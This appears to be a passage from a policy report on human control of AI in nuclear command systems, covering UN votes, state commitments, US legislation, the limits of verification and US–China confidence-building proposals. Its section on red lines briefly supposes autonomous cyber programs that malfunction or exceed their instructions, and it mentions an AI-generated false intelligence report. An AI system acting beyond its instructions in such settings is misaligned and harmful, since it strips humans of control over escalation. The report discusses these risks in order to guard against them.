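*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, offers a more general explanation. According to the paper, the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent the resolution from creating expectations about how states should behave, which even a non-binding resolution can do. This explanation fits the voting better than the official reason does. All six sponsors of the draft have also joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the three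 Western governments reject, so those governments may have seen the resolution as part of a campaign against nuclear weapons themselves.

Hostility to the United Nations' work on AI explains only the American vote. The United States also opposed the wider resolution on military AI that autumn, but France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained, so they must have objected to something about the nuclear text.

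Other nuclear-armed states had their own reasons. According to RSIS, Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did, and China's reasoning was similar to that of the states that voted against. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more, including risks outside NC3, and thought it did not account for differences in how states run NC3 systems and what they disclose about them.

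Mexico had already softened the text to win over such states. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the resolution had lost much of its ambition in the process, and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". Bjertén and Varella (2025), writing in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* for a campaign group that follows the committee's work, called it a sign of "grave danger" that nuclear-armed states and some of their allies had not supported the text.

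That seems too strong as a description of what these governments intend. Nothing in their explanations suggests that they want machines to make launch decisions, and three of them promised the opposite. They refused to let other states define the promise or ask about it. This still seriously limits the norm, because a state that accepts a rule only in its own words, and denies that others may demand compliance, keeps most of its freedom to reinterpret the rule later.

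The resolution may matter less for the vote itself than for putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, so that governments would have to take positions on it again. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry between states and by their uneven commitments.

### Influence or coincidence?

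Seven governments could have reached similar positions independently. Few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war, and officials would have faced the question anyway once AI became a public concern. Later statements can be attributed to the 2022 declarations only where evidence links the two.

The Seoul Blueprint has the clearest connection to the 2022 declarations. Its nuclear sentence repeats their phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing", which is too long and unusual to be a coincidence. The General Assembly's resolution also quotes the phrase and names two of the governments that wrote it. Reuse of the wording does not show whether the declarations changed anyone's plans.

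Pakistan's submission is a different kind of evidence. It refers to other states' commitments and endorses the principle behind them, so Pakistan was responding to the declarations, or to others like them, when it took a position.

The evidence on China comes mostly from Vaddi and his former colleague Chris McGuire, who both describe an American effort to obtain the statement. McGuire said the effort grew out of the American commitment. Both men have an interest in seeing their work as effective, but the timing supports their account, since Dean made his invitation publicly six months before Xi accepted a version of it.

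However, China had already been advocating human control of weapons since at least 2021. American diplomacy probably explains why China applied the idea explicitly to nuclear weapons, and why it did so that month in a joint statement, but it is less likely to be the source of the idea. That would also explain why China returned to its own wording after the meeting.

Coincidence is harder to rule out for India and Russia. Neither copied the Western phrase, and no participant has publicly described how the statements came about. By 2026, both governments had attended a General Assembly debate on the subject, and Russia was writing for a conference where the United States and France also reported on human control. They may have been responding to that debate, to the earlier declarations, or to neither.

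Scharre and Depp (2026), who argued in 2024 for China to make a commitment, see "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states and much work left to do. That is about right as a description of how widely states have made the commitment, but it does not address whether the commitment affects what they do.

### A promise that has not yet cost anything

As far as outsiders can tell, every state that made the promise was already keeping it. Their continued compliance therefore can't show that the declarations restrain them.

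The promise has also faced little pressure. Scharre and Depp think that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Defense Department, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. A real test would require a government to have an automated system available, believe it would work, fear losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war, and still refuse to switch it on. Outsiders might never learn of such a test.

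War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran. If that account is right, the danger came from what people believed, not from a machine with authority to launch. The Biden–Xi sentence doesn't cover that kind of danger, so both countries could have gone to war without breaking it.

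Other military restraints have weakened under pressure, which suggests that the 2022 declarations might too. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of voluntary European confidence-building measures. By 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had begun to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, even though it was legally binding. They cited their defence needs and the threat from Russia. Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime, but that promise does not cover wartime, when it would have more use for them.

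The comparison with landmines is limited because a government on Russia's border can see a clear military use for them, while the case for automating a nuclear launch is much weaker for most states. Those states would therefore be under less pressure to abandon a promise not to automate. But a state that did come to want automation could abandon a sentence in a report to a conference more easily than a treaty.

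Criticism of violators is just as hard to find, partly because there are no confirmed violators. The most likely occasion for it so far was in the autumn of 2025, when Russia tested Poseidon, its nuclear-powered underwater drone. The American delegate told the First Committee that Russia was developing "novel and destabilizing" nuclear systems, but did not mention human control. That was reasonable, since a human may well order Poseidon's launch and the promise doesn't forbid autonomous delivery. But the United States passed up a chance to extend the norm to such weapons, for which McGuire thinks another clear line might be possible.

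States might not react strongly even to an obvious breach. Bjertén and Varella report that surprisingly few governments at the same session mentioned President Trump's order to resume American nuclear testing. Yet the restraint on testing is one of the best established in nuclear policy, with a treaty that 187 states have signed, although it has never entered into force. An underground explosion also shows up on seismographs around the world, whereas a change in launch software would probably stay secret until someone leaked it or the system failed.

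So far, governments and campaigners have mostly criticised states for refusing to make a commitment or to accept one worded by others, as Egypt did after the vote. This criticism puts some pressure on Israel and North Korea to make a statement, and on China to repeat what it said in 2024, but hardly any on a state that signs every commitment it is asked to and then develops software without regard to them.

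## Could the commitment be made binding or checked?

A promise in a posture review has no legal force, and outsiders cannot see whether a state keeps it. Legislators could make the promise binding by writing it into law, which members of the US Congress have been trying to do since 2023. Checking compliance would require inspectors or some substitute for them, but no nuclear-armed state is known to have offered to let foreigners examine its launch software.

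### From a spending ban to a statement of policy

In April 2023 Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* with Republican Ken Buck and fellow Democrat Don Beyer. Five days later Senator Ed Markey introduced a nearly identical Senate bill with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The sponsors quoted the National Security Commission on AI's recommendation and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's sentence on keeping a human in the loop.

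The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapon that lacked "meaningful human control". It defined this as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over "the time, location, and manner of use".

The word "time" matters because the commission's proposal had left open when the human must decide. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, a president would choose the targets in peacetime and software would later judge when to launch, so the president could claim control over the targets but hardly over the time of launch.

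The bill had two weaknesses. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself, so a government could argue that a system firing at targets fixed in advance falls outside the definition. It also covered only money spent "to use" such a system, which would have left the Pentagon free to build and test one. The 1987 law on missile defences was stricter because it also forbade development.

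LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors for the House bill and records no progress after its referral to committee. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Senate bill as defunct.

Congress did pass section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress first welcomes the use of AI to protect strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons in the stockpile work. It then declares a national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which include checking messages from command authorities and requiring human action in executing the president's decision.

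A spending ban has more legal force than a statement of policy. The US government may spend only what Congress appropriates, so a ban removes its authority to pay for the forbidden activity. Officials who spend the money anyway risk discipline or prosecution, and auditors can look for the payments. Section 1638, a statement of policy, sets no penalty and requires no report. An official who ignored it would go against the policy but would not break a specific prohibition.

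Even a spending ban would be harder to enforce against an automatic launch function than against a bomber or a missile. A few salaried programmers could add the function to existing equipment without creating a separate item in the budget.

Section 1638 protects the human actions that carry out a president's decision, on the assumption that the president makes it. Encode, an advocacy group that says it helped to develop the provision, claims more for it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, describing it as ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control.

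### The 2026 bills

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted this provision, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

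Other senators' bills would restrict AI at different steps. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would bar the Defense Department from using AI to execute a nuclear launch. A bill by Kirsten Gillibrand would ban using AI to execute a launch or select nuclear targets, according to her office.

| Text | What it would bar or discourage | Legal form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate bills, 2023 | Launch or targeting by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control | Spending ban | Neither became law |
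| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | AI that compromises nuclear safeguards | Statement of policy | Law |
| Slotkin bill, 2026 | AI executing a launch | Prohibition | Introduced |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | AI selecting targets or executing a launch | Prohibition | Introduced |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | AI deciding to launch | Prohibition | Unfinished in November 2026 |

The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on using AI for targeting. That omission is defensible for peacetime planning, because planners have time to check the software's output. They would not have that time in a crisis, and the committee's clause on launch decisions would not cover a program that drew up new targets while the president waited.

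The draft also contains rules that would make military AI easier to check internally. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Its operational testing office would judge whether the systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request that year would have cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The rules concern autonomous weapons and military AI in general, so it is uncertain how far they would apply to nuclear command.

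The clause may never become law. *Defense Readout* (2026), a mid-November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the committee approved its bill 18 to 9, but that the Senate failed in July to get enough votes to begin debating it. The House passed its own version 216 to 212. Staff were then negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that date, so the clause could well return.

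In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems made a broader proposal when it recommended that the British government lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government replied by repeating its promise of human political control over nuclear weapons. This left the recommendation largely unanswered, because a prime minister can keep political control while AI helps with warning and communications, uses the committee wanted to prohibit. However, the prohibition would have needed an agreed definition of AI.

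Any of these measures would bind only the country that adopted it. A rival could read the law but could not see whether the armed forces obeyed it. Some members of Congress are better placed to check, because they can examine classified programmes. A law would still give a rival some evidence of the country's intentions, because a government that planned to automate launch would have a reason to oppose it, and because repealing it would take a public vote.

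### Why inspection would prove so little

Lin points out that in earlier arms control, satellites could detect a country building submarines and missile silos or testing its missiles. Satellites cannot show what a computer is doing, so even an inspector standing next to the machine would need to view the code actually running on it, and a determined government could disguise its purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

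Inspectors who had a complete copy of a machine-learning program might still not know how it would assess an unusual attack, because it contains no rules they could read.

The promise about launch raises the easier question of whether a program's output can reach the missiles without a person acting. An inspector could visit a launch control centre, watch a crew turn its keys and confirm that nothing happens until they do. This would be evidence about that centre, but it would not rule out another route to the missiles. Perimeter's command rockets could launch Soviet silo missiles without the regimental crews, so an inspector who watched those crews would have learned nothing about Perimeter.

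To rule out another route, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere. American NC3 includes an estimated 250 systems. If one of them contained a hidden launch function and inspectors chose ten at random, they would have a 4 per cent chance of picking the right one, and they would still have to recognise the function. Written orders could also remove most of the human judgement, without any change to the software, by telling an officer to confirm whatever the screen shows.

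Software can also change as soon as the inspectors leave. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program, would partly solve this because altering the program changes the code. Inspectors could compare fingerprints on each visit without reading the program. A match would show that the computer still ran the same software, but not what the software did or whether a different computer had taken over the task. Every security fix would also change the fingerprint, and the two sides would have to argue about each one.

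Inspections could also reveal too much. Inspectors who traced the path from the sensors to the missiles would learn which command post or radio link retaliation depended on, and an enemy planning a first strike would want that information. A state with submarines safely at sea could perhaps reveal some of it without much danger, but it would be too dangerous for a state that doubts its weapons or leaders would survive, which is also the kind of state with the most reason to automate.

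Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear arms control Lin cites, was less pessimistic than Lin about verifying agreements on AI. He thought that, with substantial preparation, verification for AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as it had been in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include ways of inspecting hardware without exposing its owner's secrets.

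Counting chips is a credible way to check commitments about training very large models, since inspectors can physically count them. It is much less useful for nuclear launch, because a rule such as "launch if contact with the capital is lost and sensors detect explosions" needs no advanced chips. Soviet engineers built equipment to check similar conditions in the 1980s.

Lin's argument is also narrower than his conclusion suggests. He mainly discusses agreements to give up AI that could help destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and adds that a state would have to weigh an agreement's benefits against the useful capabilities it would lose. Most states would give up far less by promising not to automate launch, so they have less reason to cheat, but a rival would still have no way to tell which states are the exceptions.

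### What governments could do without inspectors

Several measures would reduce the danger without giving a rival access to a command post. They would reveal much less than inspection, so states would have to rely more on trust.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | The wording of the rule and who voted for it | That secret programmes obey it |
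| Internal fail-safe review | That a review took place, and whatever the government publishes | That the reviewers saw everything and the government fixed what they found |
| Shared definition of human control | Which arrangements the other side says it would count as breaches | That its real systems meet the definition |
| Agreed red lines | Which machine actions the other side has renounced | That a person approved any attack that does occur |
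| Incident hotline | That something has gone wrong, and perhaps in which system | That the caller is telling the truth |

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Congress ordered one in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, covering the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and of command and warning systems.

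In September 2026, Isabelle Williams called for every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that account for AI, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She argued that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately, but that neither assumption is safe with AI. She added that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

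A review of this kind could find uses of AI that the promise of human control doesn't cover. Reviewers with the right clearances could trace an assessment in the president's briefing back to the program that first labelled a vehicle in an image. Unlike foreign inspectors, they could look for weaknesses without revealing them to an enemy. But the review is meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. If a government had deliberately decided to automate retaliation, a launch by that system would be neither, and the reviewers might only check that the system worked.

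The other three measures require two governments to agree. In September 2026, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for the United States and China. Both had taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published in The Straits Times.

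### What would count as human control?

Jiang wanted the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Even proposals within the US Congress differ on what human control requires. The 2023 bill required a person to control the time of use, which suggests a human in the loop. The 2026 Senate draft requires that people be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down, which on its own would allow a human on the loop. American lawmakers could describe both as human control, and a Chinese official would have no way of knowing which one an American promise meant.

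Lin also prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to "in the loop" because, even without a firm definition, they direct attention to what the person is supposed to do. That is a reason to use them to start a discussion, but two governments could adopt such a phrase and leave it as vague as "in the loop".

Governments could work out a definition of human control by discussing imaginary systems. They could ask whether it covers a computer that launches on conditions a leader approved a year earlier, or an officer who has ten seconds to confirm a warning and no other source of information. Each side could answer without describing its own arrangements. The answers would not prove that either side kept to them, but a refusal to rule out the first system would be informative. The answers would also give officials inside each government specific grounds for objecting to a programme that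 violated them.

### Red lines around a rival's command system

Jiang and Sisson also proposed red lines that go beyond the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi. Jiang would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would also add protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

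Cyberattacks are included because an autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country it attacked might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack, perhaps as the first move in a nuclear war.

This kind of red line is somewhat easier to check than a country's promise about its own launch software, because the victim may detect the intrusion. But Sisson's rule prohibits only attacks that no person approved, and the victim could not tell from the intrusion whether anyone had approved it. The rule could even make a crisis worse, because a government that trusted its rival to follow it would conclude that any attack on its nuclear command was deliberate.

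A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command, whoever or whatever started them, would avoid that problem, since any detected attack would be a breach. But it would require both militaries to give up an option they may want in a war, so they would probably resist it more than the promise about launch.

### A hotline that someone answers

Jiang's last proposal was a dedicated military hotline for incidents involving AI. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Officers could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that they were still investigating it.

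Such a call would reveal that a government had lost control of one of its systems, which few armed forces would willingly admit to a rival. The rival would also have to consider that the caller might be lying, since a government that had attacked on purpose would have reason to call it an accident. The claim would be more convincing if the caller also gave information that helped the rival stop the attack.

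China and the United States already have a military crisis line, but its record is poor. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned its usefulness, noting that Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. She says no Chinese official wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days or longer. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after the September summit will have the same problem unless Beijing lets the officers who staff it talk before its leaders have decided.
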